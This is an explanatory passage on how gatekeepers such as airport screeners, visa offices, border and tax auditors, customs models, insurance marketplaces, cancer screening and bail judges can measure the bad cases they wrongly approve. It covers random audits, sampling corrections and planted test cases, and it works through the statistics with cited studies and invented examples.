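Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, found weaknesses on both sides of the debate. They objected to Chakrabarti and Strauss's argument because a terrorist group may have few members to choose from. Intelligence services may also know that the members are connected, in which case the members' risk scores are not independent.

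Their most interesting objection is that a test can deter an attacker. Suppose a lone terrorist will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him for the close search, which would catch him 85% of the time. If he isn't flagged, he gets the basic check, which would catch him 20% of the time. Without a test, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a test flight first, there is a 60% chance that he is flagged, learns that his chance of success is only 15%, and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Testing therefore reduces the overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32%.

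The example depends on the size of the group. If a second member with an independent score could step in, the chance that at least one of them avoids being flagged would be 64%, and the chance of a successful attack would rise to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for larger groups, but these would need different numbers.

They are just as critical of profiling's supporters. One study had put the system's chance of selecting a terrorist at 90% to 96%, yet the system flagged only six of the 19 hijackers on September 11. Three more drew extra attention because of their travel documents. The extra checks did not look for the box cutters they used, so all nine boarded, and a place in the fast lane would have made no difference to them.

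Martonosi and Barnett guess that a future profile might flag half of all terrorists. With Chakrabarti and Strauss's detection rates, such a profile would catch 51% of the attackers who had not tested it, compared with 29% under random selection. Profiling would catch more attackers overall unless at least about 88% of them had learned to avoid it. Careful terrorist groups might well learn to do this, but many people who get past other gates never study them. According to Tuckett, Home Office intelligence staff regard overstaying a visa as opportunistic rather than organised. A profile that a determined adversary could evade may still work well against opportunists.

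Both papers' results support improving the basic check that everyone goes through. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising its detection rate from 25% to 40% lifts the random system's total from 29% to nearly 43%. The difference between random selection and a profile that the attacker has learned to avoid is only three points. With Martonosi and Barnett's guesses, a one-point improvement in the basic check adds one point to the overall detection rate, while a one-point improvement in the profile's accuracy adds only 0.3. They do not recommend a policy, because nobody knows the real numbers and a point may cost more to gain in the basic check than in the profile, or the reverse.

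### Five ways to reach the light check

Adversaries can learn which lane they are in by making test trips, but sometimes the operator reveals it in advance. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* responds to a warning from experts that the bar codes on boarding passes showed whether a passenger would get a full or a limited check. Someone who knows this before leaving home can decide what to carry, which defeats the screening even when selection is random. The article suggests making the random choice at the checkpoint, with a pair of dice if necessary.

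An applicant who knows the markers of low risk can acquire them. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam took a ferry from Canada to Washington state with explosives in his car, planning to bomb Los Angeles airport. French and Canadian police wanted him, but Chakrabarti and Strauss recount that he carried papers in a false name and that a background check on that name found nothing. Diana Dean, a customs officer, caught him when she had his car searched because he seemed nervous. Some applicants to Canada's Student Direct Stream also used forged documents to appear low risk.

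An adversary can take over someone else's good record instead of building one. The Hacker News (2026) describes two Chrome browser extensions that changed owners. ShotBird received a "Featured" label in January 2025 and still had it when its developer transferred the extension to someone else about a year later. QuickLens changed owners on 1 February 2026, and an update on 17 February kept its original features but added malicious ones. If a store approves a product rather than its owner, whoever buys the product also gets the approval. A criminal who took over a member's account in one of the verified-access programmes for AI models might get looser safeguards in the same way.

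Other adversaries earn trust themselves and abuse it later. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) describes a group that ran five harmless extensions, three of which it had uploaded in 2018 and 2019. One, Clean Master, gained "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, when the five had more than 300,000 installations, the group sent out a malicious update. The extensions then recorded every website their users visited and could run any code the attackers sent to the browser (The Hacker News, 2025).

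Koi Security, the company that exposed ShadyPanda, had already found 18 malicious extensions for Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser, with 2.3 million users between them. Several had badges or featured placement, and the code of some had been clean for years. Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (2025) calls such programs "sleeper agents" during their harmless period. The browsers installed the malicious updates automatically, without users' approval. Koi sells tools for vetting extensions, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its total also counts everyone who had an extension installed, whether or not they are known to have lost anything.

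Koi blames the stores' verification process but doesn't say whether people or software checked the updates, so we can't attribute these errors to a machine. The original approvals may have been correct, since the code was harmless at the time. The error of leniency was accepting the later updates. Similarly, a bank customer can correctly approve a payee whose account later becomes dangerous.

Finally, an applicant can move to the easiest route. Tuckett reports that Home Office staff noticed visit visa applications from one country fall while seasonal-worker applications from there rose. People who expected to be refused as visitors had a reason to switch, because officers cannot refuse a seasonal worker merely for seeming insincere. But Tuckett gives no figures, and the sponsors may have recruited more workers there. The Home Office could test whether people switched by checking how many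 new seasonal-worker applicants had previously applied for visit visas.

The figures for short-term English students are more informative, though they don't show where the applicants came from. Applications rose from 7,238 in the year to June 2024 to 13,780 in the following year. For most of that second year, officers had no explicit test of genuineness. The Home Office judged many of the applications poor and refused 68%. Quarterly applications peaked at 5,569 in the last quarter of 2024 and fell to 1,369 in the second quarter of 2025, when the new test came in. The test can't explain the whole fall, because refusals had been rising since the previous summer and student applications vary with the seasons.

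### When applicants adapt

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses this kind of behaviour as a game. In its opening example, a school knows that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

In the game, the gatekeeper moves first and publishes a rule. Each applicant then decides whether to change something about themselves, at a cost, to satisfy the rule. The gatekeeper wants to judge applicants as they were before the change. Acceptance is worth +1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant will make any change that costs less than 2 if it turns a rejection into an acceptance.

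A gatekeeper that expects applicants to game its test can raise the bar. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 more to get a place. If the bar is 100, a home that started with 50 books can get in. If the bar is 150, only homes that started with at least 100 can reach it, but many of these suitable families must buy useless books to get in. In practice, a suitable family that doesn't know the rule or can't afford the books would be wrongly denied.

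Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method to find a nearly optimal rule when costs follow a simple pattern like this one. They prove that no efficient method can solve the problem for arbitrary costs, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies predictions that change what they predict, likewise describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

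"Strategic Classification" (Hardt et al., 2016) tested a spam classifier on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the posts were spam. A spammer can easily change a post's length, but removing the link defeats the post's purpose, so the classifier treated the link as harder to manipulate. In simulations where spammers adapted, the classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even if the spammers adapted only a little and the assumptions about how hard each feature is to change were partly wrong. Those assumptions were rough guesses, however, and no real spammer took part.

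The same reasoning explains why error rates measured before deployment can be too low. The invented permit office approved 600 of its 2,000 ineligible applicants, a false-accept rate of 30%. Suppose a quarter of the 1,400 it stopped learn the gate's criteria and change their applications to pass. The office now approves 950, and the false-accept rate rises to 47.5% with no change to the gate. The share of approvals that are errors rises only from 0.62% to 0.98%.

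Operators often respond by keeping their rules secret. The Home Office does this with the risk profiles in CARS, its visa-sorting tool. David Bolt, who led the inspection that Tuckett published, accepted that the department must avoid helping people get around the checks, but wanted more openness. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Secrecy may still delay adversaries, especially if testing the system is slow or expensive.

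Frequent updates are another defence. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a gatekeeper that reacts quickly can reverse the order of play, so that applicants in effect choose their behaviour first and the gatekeeper responds. In one setting the paper analyses, both sides prefer this order. Quick updates would also weaken the carnival booth strategy, which needs a stable profile. But the Home Office reviews a new CARS profile within six months and then normally once a year, unless something prompts an earlier review. Faster updates would help only if false approvals were also discovered sooner.

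### Why unpredictable checks help

In game theory, an inspection game is a contest between a possible cheat and an inspector with limited time. If the inspector follows a predictable pattern, cheats can avoid the checks. Random checks let them learn only the odds of being inspected.

Let *p* be the chance that the inspector checks an applicant, *d* the chance that a check exposes a cheat, *G* the gain from cheating successfully and *L* the penalty for getting caught. A cheat gains *G* with probability 1 − *pd* and loses *L* with probability *pd*, so cheating stops paying when

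*p* ≥ *G* / (*d* × (*G* + *L*))

Suppose a check exposes 75% of cheats and the penalty is 19 times the gain. An office then needs to check about 6.7% of applicants to deter cheating. If it checks 8% at random, it deters everyone who weighs the expected gain against the expected penalty. If it uses the same staff to select 6% by profile and 2% at random, cheating is worthwhile for anyone who knows that the profile won't flag them, because deterrence depends on the rate of checking that each applicant expects to face, not the overall rate.

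A random check still works if everyone knows the odds, unlike a secret profile. The office can publish its 8%, as long as applicants cannot find out whether they are among the 8% while they can still change what they submit. The boarding passes failed this condition. For software that gains trust and then turns malicious, the checks also have to continue after the first approval, because a check at entry would find nothing.

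Random checks are hard to keep up once they work. If nobody cheats, the inspector finds nothing and has a reason to spend his time on something else, but once he stops checking, people have a reason to cheat again. Without a firm commitment, the game settles into an equilibrium where the inspector checks at random and some people still cheat. An organisation can do better by fixing the rate of checks in advance and keeping to it even when they find little. Random checks will catch fewer cheats per hour than a good profile would if nobody adapted to it, but they also provide the data for measuring the false-accept rate.

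Deterrence also needs a penalty. If *L* is zero and a check exposes 75% of cheats, the formula requires checking 133% of applicants, which is impossible, so cheating is always worth trying. Canada's immigration department came close to this situation when it did not consider enforcement against any of the 800 study permit holders whose deception it had uncovered.

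## How many approvals must be checked to know the false-accept rate?

Random checks deter cheats and are also the most direct way to find out how many bad cases a gatekeeper approves. Rarer errors take more checks to measure. An audit of 2,000 approvals gives the invented permit office a rough answer, but a gate that makes one false approval in 10,000 needs an audit of tens of thousands.

### Reviewing only the denials

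The permit office stopped 1,400 of its 2,000 ineligible applicants and approved the other 600. Suppose reviewers re-examine all 3,360 denials and none of the approvals. They find 1,400 ineligible applicants, all of whom the gate stopped, so its catch rate (100% minus the false-accept rate) appears to be 100%. They also find 1,960 eligible applicants, all of whom were denied, so the gate appears to stop every eligible applicant too. Both figures result from reviewing only denials, so neither measures the gate's performance.

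This is verification bias, which statisticians first studied in medicine. Doctors often order a biopsy only when a cheaper test is positive, so they seldom discover the cancers that test missed. Begg and Greenes published a method to correct for this bias in 1983. For each test result, it takes the share of verified patients who had the disease and applies that share to everyone with the same result.

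To use the correction, the permit office has to review some approvals. Suppose it audits 2,000 of its 96,640 approvals at random and finds 12 errors. Simply adding these to the results for denials would give a catch rate of 1,400 out of 1,412, or 99%, which is still far too high. But 12 errors in 2,000 is 0.6%, and 0.6% of all the approvals is about 580. The estimated catch rate is therefore

1,400 / (1,400 + 580) ≈ 71%

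The estimate is close to the true rate of 70%, but the office cannot know that. Another random sample might easily have contained eight errors or 17. The 95% range is about 300 to 1,010 missed applicants, so the catch rate could be anywhere between 58% and 82%. Auditing four times as many approvals would roughly halve the width of that range, to between 65% and 77% if the share of errors stayed the same.

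The correction also depends on how reviewers choose cases. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction works when the decision to verify a patient depends only on the test result. If doctors also send patients who have worrying symptoms, the verified patients are sicker than the rest. Likewise, an office that reviewed only approvals that had prompted a tip-off would find many errors, and applying that error rate to every approval would greatly overestimate the total.

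Precision depends on how many approvals the office checks and hardly at all on their share of the total. Checking a fixed percentage, such as the 2% of work visa decisions that British managers reviewed, can therefore be ample for a large office and nearly useless for a small one.

### When an audit finds nothing

If *p* is the share of approvals that are errors, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if *n* checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three).

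A manager who checks 100 approvals and finds nothing wrong can therefore say only that the error share is probably below 3%. At the permit office, 3% of approvals would be about 2,900 people, more than twice as many as the 1,400 ineligible applicants the gate stopped, so the false-accept rate could still be 67%. If 2,000 checks found nothing wrong, the limit would fall to 0.15%, or about 145 people, and the catch rate would probably be above 90%.

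To show that errors are rarer than one in 10,000, an office must check about 30,000 approvals and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 10,000 hours, enough to occupy five or six people for a year. A gate that made exactly one error in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing this audit, so a gate has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing.

Estimating the share of approvals that are wrong takes more checks than showing that it is below a given limit, because the estimate's precision depends on how many errors the audit finds. If the audit finds 100 errors, the margin of error is about 20% of the estimate in either direction.

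| True error share of approvals | Errors expected in 2,000 checks | Checks needed to find about 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62% (the permit office) | 12 | 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 1,000,000 |

For very rare errors, developers often rely on planted test cases instead, as the makers of safety classifiers do.

### Checking risky approvals more often

An office can estimate its false-accept rate more precisely with the same number of audits if it samples more heavily from approvals that are more likely to be wrong, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose 10,000 of the permit office's approvals scored close to the threshold, and 500 of the 600 ineligible people are in that group. The other 86,640 approvals looked safe and include the remaining 100 ineligible people. The office audits 1,000 approvals from each group.

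| Group | Approvals | Audited | Errors found | Each audited case stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Looked safe | 86,640 | 1,000 | 1 | 86.64 | 87 |
| Total | 96,640 | 2,000 | 51 | | 587 |

An auditor who ignored the weights would report an error share of 2.6% (51 errors in 2,000 audits), four times the true figure. The weighted estimate is 587 errors, close to the true 600. Its margin of error is about a third smaller than that of a purely random audit of the same size. A random audit would need about 4,300 checks to be as precise.

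Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the group that looked safe. The audit found one error there, and finding one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate by 87. If an office moved all its audits to the risky group, where they find far more errors, it would learn nothing about the other 86,640 approvals, since no weight can make up for a group that nobody samples. A fast lane is usually the group that looks safe, so an office is most tempted to stop auditing the approvals it knows least about.

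### When the auditor is wrong

All these calculations assume that the auditor is always right. Suppose instead that the auditor catches every bad case but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. Because almost all approvals are good, even this low rate produces many false alarms. In a random audit of 2,000 approvals, the auditor would flag 22, of which 12 are real errors and about 10 are the auditor's mistakes. This raises the estimated error share from 0.6% to 1.1% and lowers the gatekeeper's estimated catch rate from 71% to 57%. A larger sample doesn't correct the bias, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the sample.

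The formula for correcting a biased AI judge would also work here, but it needs the auditor's false-alarm rate, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate would shift the estimate by a sixth. Measuring the rate that precisely would take about 19,000 cases already known to be good. Having a second, more careful reviewer check the 22 flagged cases would take much less work.

Rechecking only the flagged cases cannot find errors that the first auditor missed. If the auditor overlooks half of the wrong approvals, perhaps because the forgeries are convincing, the audit finds six errors instead of 12, and the gatekeeper appears to catch 83% of ineligible applicants. A full audit therefore has to include evidence that the gatekeeper didn't have, such as a call to the employer named on the form.

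### Sampling both payments and refusals

The state agencies that run US unemployment insurance under federal oversight have a programme for regularly re-investigating samples of both their payments and their denials. According to the programme's technical description, *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, states draw a random sample of paid claims every week. They sample denials in three groups, depending on whether the agency refused the claim because of past earnings, the way the job ended, or a question about continuing eligibility, such as availability for work. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* gives states guidelines and dates for completing the 2025 samples of payments and denials.

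*Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (Miller, 2026) reports that the programme made about $5.6 billion in improper payments in the 2025 fiscal year, a rate of 14.9%. This rate is close to the share of approvals, by value, that were wrong, but not identical, because improper payments also include underpayments to people who were entitled to more.

Sampling denials helps a different group of critics. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the workers' rights organisation NELP, explains how to use the denial data to find states that wrongly refuse eligible workers.

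A Department of Labor specimen report for a made-up state, ZZ, shows how precise such samples can be. The state audits 128 of 24,304 denials based on past earnings and estimates that 11.55% were improper, give or take 5.95 points. For denials based on how the job ended, the estimate is 0.76%, give or take 1.48 points, which would put the lower limit below zero. The 0.76% corresponds to one error in 131 audits, and the usual formula for the margin is unreliable with so few errors. An exact calculation puts the upper limit at about 4%, not the 2.2% implied by the report. An office that used the same formula on a small audit of its approvals could understate how high its false-accept rate might be.

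An analyst would have to convert the payment and denial samples to the same unit before using them to calculate the false-accept rate, the share of ineligible claimants the agencies paid. The payment sample counts weeks of benefit, so an ineligible person who collects for 20 weeks appears in the total 20 times, whereas the denial samples count decisions.

The precision an audit needs also depends on the programme. Federal guidelines in 2018 asked agencies to estimate improper payments to within three percentage points. Roughly 540 random checks can achieve that when about 15% of payments are wrong and each check counts equally. The same margin would be useless to the permit office, whose total error share is 0.6%.

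### Stopping drivers whom officers have cleared

A US border programme called COMPEX once estimated something very close to the false-accept rate. About 104 million passenger vehicles entered the country by land in the 2018 fiscal year, and officers cleared most of them after a brief inspection. According to GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019), a computer picked some of the cleared vehicles at random, and officers gave each one a full inspection with a standard set of checks. Anything they found was a violation that the routine inspection had missed.

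To estimate the total number of major violations, such as drug smuggling, the border agency multiplied the rate in the COMPEX sample by the number of travellers who had not been sent for a closer inspection. It added the violations that officers had caught in the normal way. The share caught was then

violations caught / (violations caught + estimated violations missed)

The permit office's 71% came from this calculation. The agency calls the result its interception rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the false-accept rate for major violations. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considers the figure too sensitive to publish. But GAO discloses that the agency's target was lower than the rate it had reached in each year from 2015 to 2018, so the target gave it no reason to improve.

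The agency did publish the share of vehicles whose passengers complied with all laws, which was above 99% in each of those years. Like the permit office's 99% rate of correct approvals, that share could stay high even if officers missed most of the smugglers.

DHS's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) acknowledges that the estimates assume the full inspections find everything. This assumption is more plausible for airport customs checks, where officers search every bag of the travellers they audit, than for checks on passengers. If both the routine and the full inspection miss a well-hidden compartment, the estimate omits it and overstates the interception rate.

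The COMPEX sample was large enough to measure overall compliance with practically no sampling error, but too small to estimate how many inadmissible people entered unlawfully through official crossings, because such entries are very rare. Between 2013 and 2020 officers found 0.05% to 0.09% of travellers inadmissible. If another 0.01% got through, officers would have to re-examine about 10,000 cleared travellers to find one of them. The agency told DHS that it could not increase the sample because of its duty to keep legitimate traffic moving.

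The agency suspended COMPEX at land crossings in March 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic, and did not restart it when traffic recovered. In February 2024 it was still reviewing the method. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the programme would not operate in the 2026 fiscal year and that officials did not know when it would resume. For more than six years, officers at land crossings have continued to count the violations they catch, but the crossings have produced no data on the violations they miss.

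### Tax audits that count and collect

The IRS accepts most tax returns as filed, so it makes an error of leniency when it fails to audit a return that understates the tax owed. It has traditionally used separate audits to measure unreported tax and to collect it. To measure it, the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year. It also uses the results to train a scoring model, then audits returns with high scores to collect the tax.

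In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct tax was already known. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It received results only for those returns, and a year late, so its choices in the first two years were random. After that, a model predicted how much extra tax an audit would find, using 500 pieces of information from each return.

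The simplest method, greedy selection, audits the returns with the highest predictions. A second method picks 90% of the audited returns that way and 10% at random. Both use the model's predictions for all returns, audited or not, to estimate the total. A variant of the second method estimates the total from the random 10% alone.

The paper's own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, selects returns from across the range of predicted risk, not only the riskiest ones. It sorts the returns into bins with similar predicted risk, then repeatedly draws a bin at random, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and picks a return from that bin with equal chances for each. The algorithm computes each return's chance of selection and weights its result by the inverse of that chance. A return with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten returns, like the borderline approvals at the permit office. A setting controls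 how strongly the method favours risky bins, and a minimum probability for each bin keeps the weights from becoming enormous.

| Method | Extra tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% greedy, 10% random, model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
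| The same audits, estimate from the random 10% | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing entirely at random would have lost more than two thirds of the revenue and put many more honest taxpayers through an audit. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced revenue by about 5%, which was within the margin of error, and cut the bias of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%.

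Henderson and colleagues favour Adaptive Bin Sampling because its estimates are right on average, which they regard as essential for many public agencies. But its individual estimates vary a lot. Counting both bias and spread, they would typically be off by 25% to 31%, compared with about 10% for the 90/10 mix with the model. An agency that needs one good figure this year might reasonably choose the mix. The argument for Adaptive Bin Sampling is stronger over several years, because random errors tend to cancel out while the model's error may persist, and the agency cannot measure that error without a random sample.

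Greedy selection found the most tax, so random audits did not improve later detection in this experiment. The researchers suggest that tax returns vary so much from year to year that even the greedy method kept encountering unfamiliar cases. They warn that this might not hold with a larger population of returns.

### Customs inspections and a model that stopped learning

At one customs service, a small number of random checks made a much bigger difference. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used several years of import records from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything. The records therefore showed which items left uninspected in the simulations were fraudulent, information an ordinary customs office never gets.

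They simulated a service that gradually reduced its inspections from 100% of imports to 10%. A machine-learning model called DATE ranked the items by likelihood of fraud, and the researchers retrained it every week on the latest inspections. In one version, DATE chose all the items to inspect. In the other, it chose nine tenths of them, and the rest were picked at random from the items it had not chosen. The table shows the extra duty collected as a share of the maximum possible from the same number of inspections.

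| Country | Imports in the data | Fraudulent share | DATE chose everything | DATE 90%, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The random inspections directly brought in only about 1% of the revenue on average, but in country T they more than tripled the total because the model learned from them. Trade there had changed quickly. For one type of goods, two countries were the main suppliers in 2015, but a third became dominant from 2017. A model that inspects only what already looks suspicious gets little information about new suppliers, so it keeps approving their goods. In countries M and N, DATE kept working without random inspections, and adding them made little difference.

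*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows mathematically that the same problem arises with insurance claims. If an insurer investigates only the claims with the highest predicted risk, its model may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigates. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted likelihood of fraud. The insurer would still investigate mostly suspicious claims, but it could select any claim to which the model gave some chance of fraud.

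Kim and colleagues also tried to improve on random picks. Their method, gATE, selects items for which the model's predictions are uncertain, favours those that might bring in more duty, and avoids choosing many similar ones. If the model has recently performed badly, perhaps because importers have learned to evade it, gATE goes back to random selection. In country T, gATE raised 57.5% of the possible revenue, compared with 56.7% for random picks. In the other two countries, it did slightly worse than random picks.

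Random picks also make it easier for an office to estimate its false-accept rate, because their odds of selection are known, whereas the odds that gATE will choose a particular item are hard to calculate. In country T, random checks on 1% of imports would amount to about 8,000 a year, four times as many as in the permit office's audit, and all of them would be on goods that the model would have let through.

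## What can be learned without reviewing approvals?

An office that never audits its approvals at random can still learn something about its errors of leniency. It can submit fake cases, wait for bad outcomes, compare strict officers with lenient ones, examine the cases it barely approved, or compare what two separate detectors find. Each of these methods relies on assumptions that a random audit doesn't need.

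### Fake applicants for health insurance

The person who invents a planted test case knows that the gate should stop it, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether an approval was wrong. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has used such cases to test the federal marketplace where people can buy subsidized health insurance. An automated system compares each applicant's details with official records, such as tax records, and the marketplace asks for documents if something doesn't match.

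In October 2024 GAO investigators applied for health insurance for four fictitious people. The marketplace approved all four, and the government paid insurers a total of about $2,350 a month for them, according to a GAO director's testimony to Congress, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025). For 2025 the investigators used 20 fictitious applicants, including the first four, and the marketplace initially approved 19. The investigators dropped the remaining application when the insurance broker handling it stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one applicant's cover because it had no proof of citizenship. In September 2025 the other 18 still had cover, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

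The test also showed where the checks failed. Two of the four applicants in 2024 used the marketplace's website, failed its online identity check, and were accepted after sending fictitious documents. The other two went through brokers, whose software flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified. Both brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the applications accepted anyway, so these errors of leniency came after an automated check had worked. In one case the marketplace confirmed an applicant's income based on documents that GAO had never sent. The deadlines for sending documents were also lenient, as they fell after the 2024 cover had ended.

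GAO warns that these results are illustrative and can't be generalised to everyone enrolled. The marketplace approved all 19 applications that the investigators completed for 2025. If GAO had picked those 19 at random from all ineligible applicants, it could be 95% confident that the false-accept rate was above 85%. But the investigators invented the applicants, and real ineligible applicants may be quite different. Some are people who misstate their income, and dishonest brokers enrol others without their knowledge. The test also doesn't measure how many ineligible people apply, so it can't show what share of the marketplace's approvals are errors.

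Repeating a test can show whether a gatekeeper has improved. GAO had similar results with fictitious applicants between 2014 and 2016, which suggests that the marketplace has not become much better at stopping them. In July 2026, GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) still described the investigation as ongoing.

Planted cases make a gate look stricter than it is if they are cruder than real fraud or if staff can tell they are planted, and more lenient if they are more sophisticated. Developers who hire attackers to test safety classifiers have the same problem.

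### Cancers that appear after a clear scan

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer also act as gatekeepers. They either give a woman a normal result, which corresponds to an approval, or call her back for more tests. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial used these cancers to test whether some scans could be read by one radiologist instead of two. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to a control group, where two radiologists read each scan, or to a group where an AI system scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. Using the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A radiologist still read every scan, so the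 AI never cleared a woman on its own.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The researchers followed all the women for two years because finding more cancers does not prove that the radiologists missed fewer. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

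| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a normal result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It is therefore good evidence that this fast lane was safe, but weaker evidence that it reduced missed cancers.

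The share of cancers caught at screening looks more impressive, and the difference is statistically significant, but about two thirds of the apparent improvement would have appeared without any reduction in interval cancers. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, the false-accept rate was 19.5% with AI and 26.2% without. These percentages imply that screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Catching them early may have helped some of the women, but some of the cancers might never have done any harm. If the AI group had caught those 76 extra cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the group without AI, its false-accept rate would have been 21.6%.

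Many interval cancers are not radiologists' errors, because the cancer was invisible on the scan or had not yet developed. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017), a review of earlier research, found that experts who re-examined the scans classified about 20% to 25% of interval cancers as missed. If a quarter of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were visible, the false-accept rate for visible cancers was about 6% rather than 19.5%.

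That quarter is uncertain too, because experts who know that a cancer followed are more likely to see signs of it in the old scan. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the share of missed cancers ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on how the experts checked. In the paper's own study of 46 interval cancers in Norway, radiologists who knew the outcome judged that eight had been obvious on the scan, 19 had shown faint or ambiguous signs, and 19 had shown nothing that warranted a recall.

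A longer follow-up also reveals more misses, but it counts more cancers that developed after the scan. Of the 19 Norwegian cancers with nothing to warrant a recall, 17 came to light in the second year after screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of scans from Britain's National Health Service, followed women for 39 months. The first radiologist to read each scan caught 43.7% of the cancers found in that time, and Google's AI system caught 54.1%. These rates are far below the Swedish ones, probably in part because the follow-up was longer and the study measured a single reader.

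Few other gatekeepers get such clear information about their approvals as radiologists do. A woman with a growing tumour will usually see a doctor even if the radiologist cleared her, and she has good reason to want a diagnosis. The screening service can then match the diagnosis to her old scan. By contrast, a visitor who overstays has a reason to hide, and Britain has no reliable exit data that would reveal the overstay. Radiologists also learn whether they were right to call a woman back, because she then has further tests.

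### Strict judges and lenient judges

Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on bail. Courts record whether released defendants come back, but nobody learns whether the jailed ones would have. Records with this gap, like a lender's, have selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to deal with the missing outcomes.

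Errors of leniency are easy to count in bail decisions, at least if the only aim is to make sure defendants appear in court. But the false-accept rate also depends on how many jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released. Courts can estimate part of that number if they assign cases roughly at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random from the same pool. The numbers are invented.

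| | Jailed | Released | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 300 | 700 | 120 |

Since the two groups are alike, the lenient judge would have released about 200 more of the strict judge's defendants, and about 60 of those would have missed court. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 100, whom even the lenient judge would have jailed, might have missed court. In total, then, between 180 and 280 would have missed court if all had been released, and the strict judge's false-accept rate is between 43% (120 out of 280) and 67% (120 out of 180).

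Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to compare software with people. Their method, called contraction, starts with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, because the court knows what all of them did. The software ranks these people by risk, and the researchers remove the riskiest 200, as if the software had jailed them. That leaves 700 releases, the same number as the strict judge made. If 90 of these 700 missed court, the software did better than the strict judge, who released 120 people who missed court. The comparison requires no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done, but it can only test software that is stricter than the most lenient judge.

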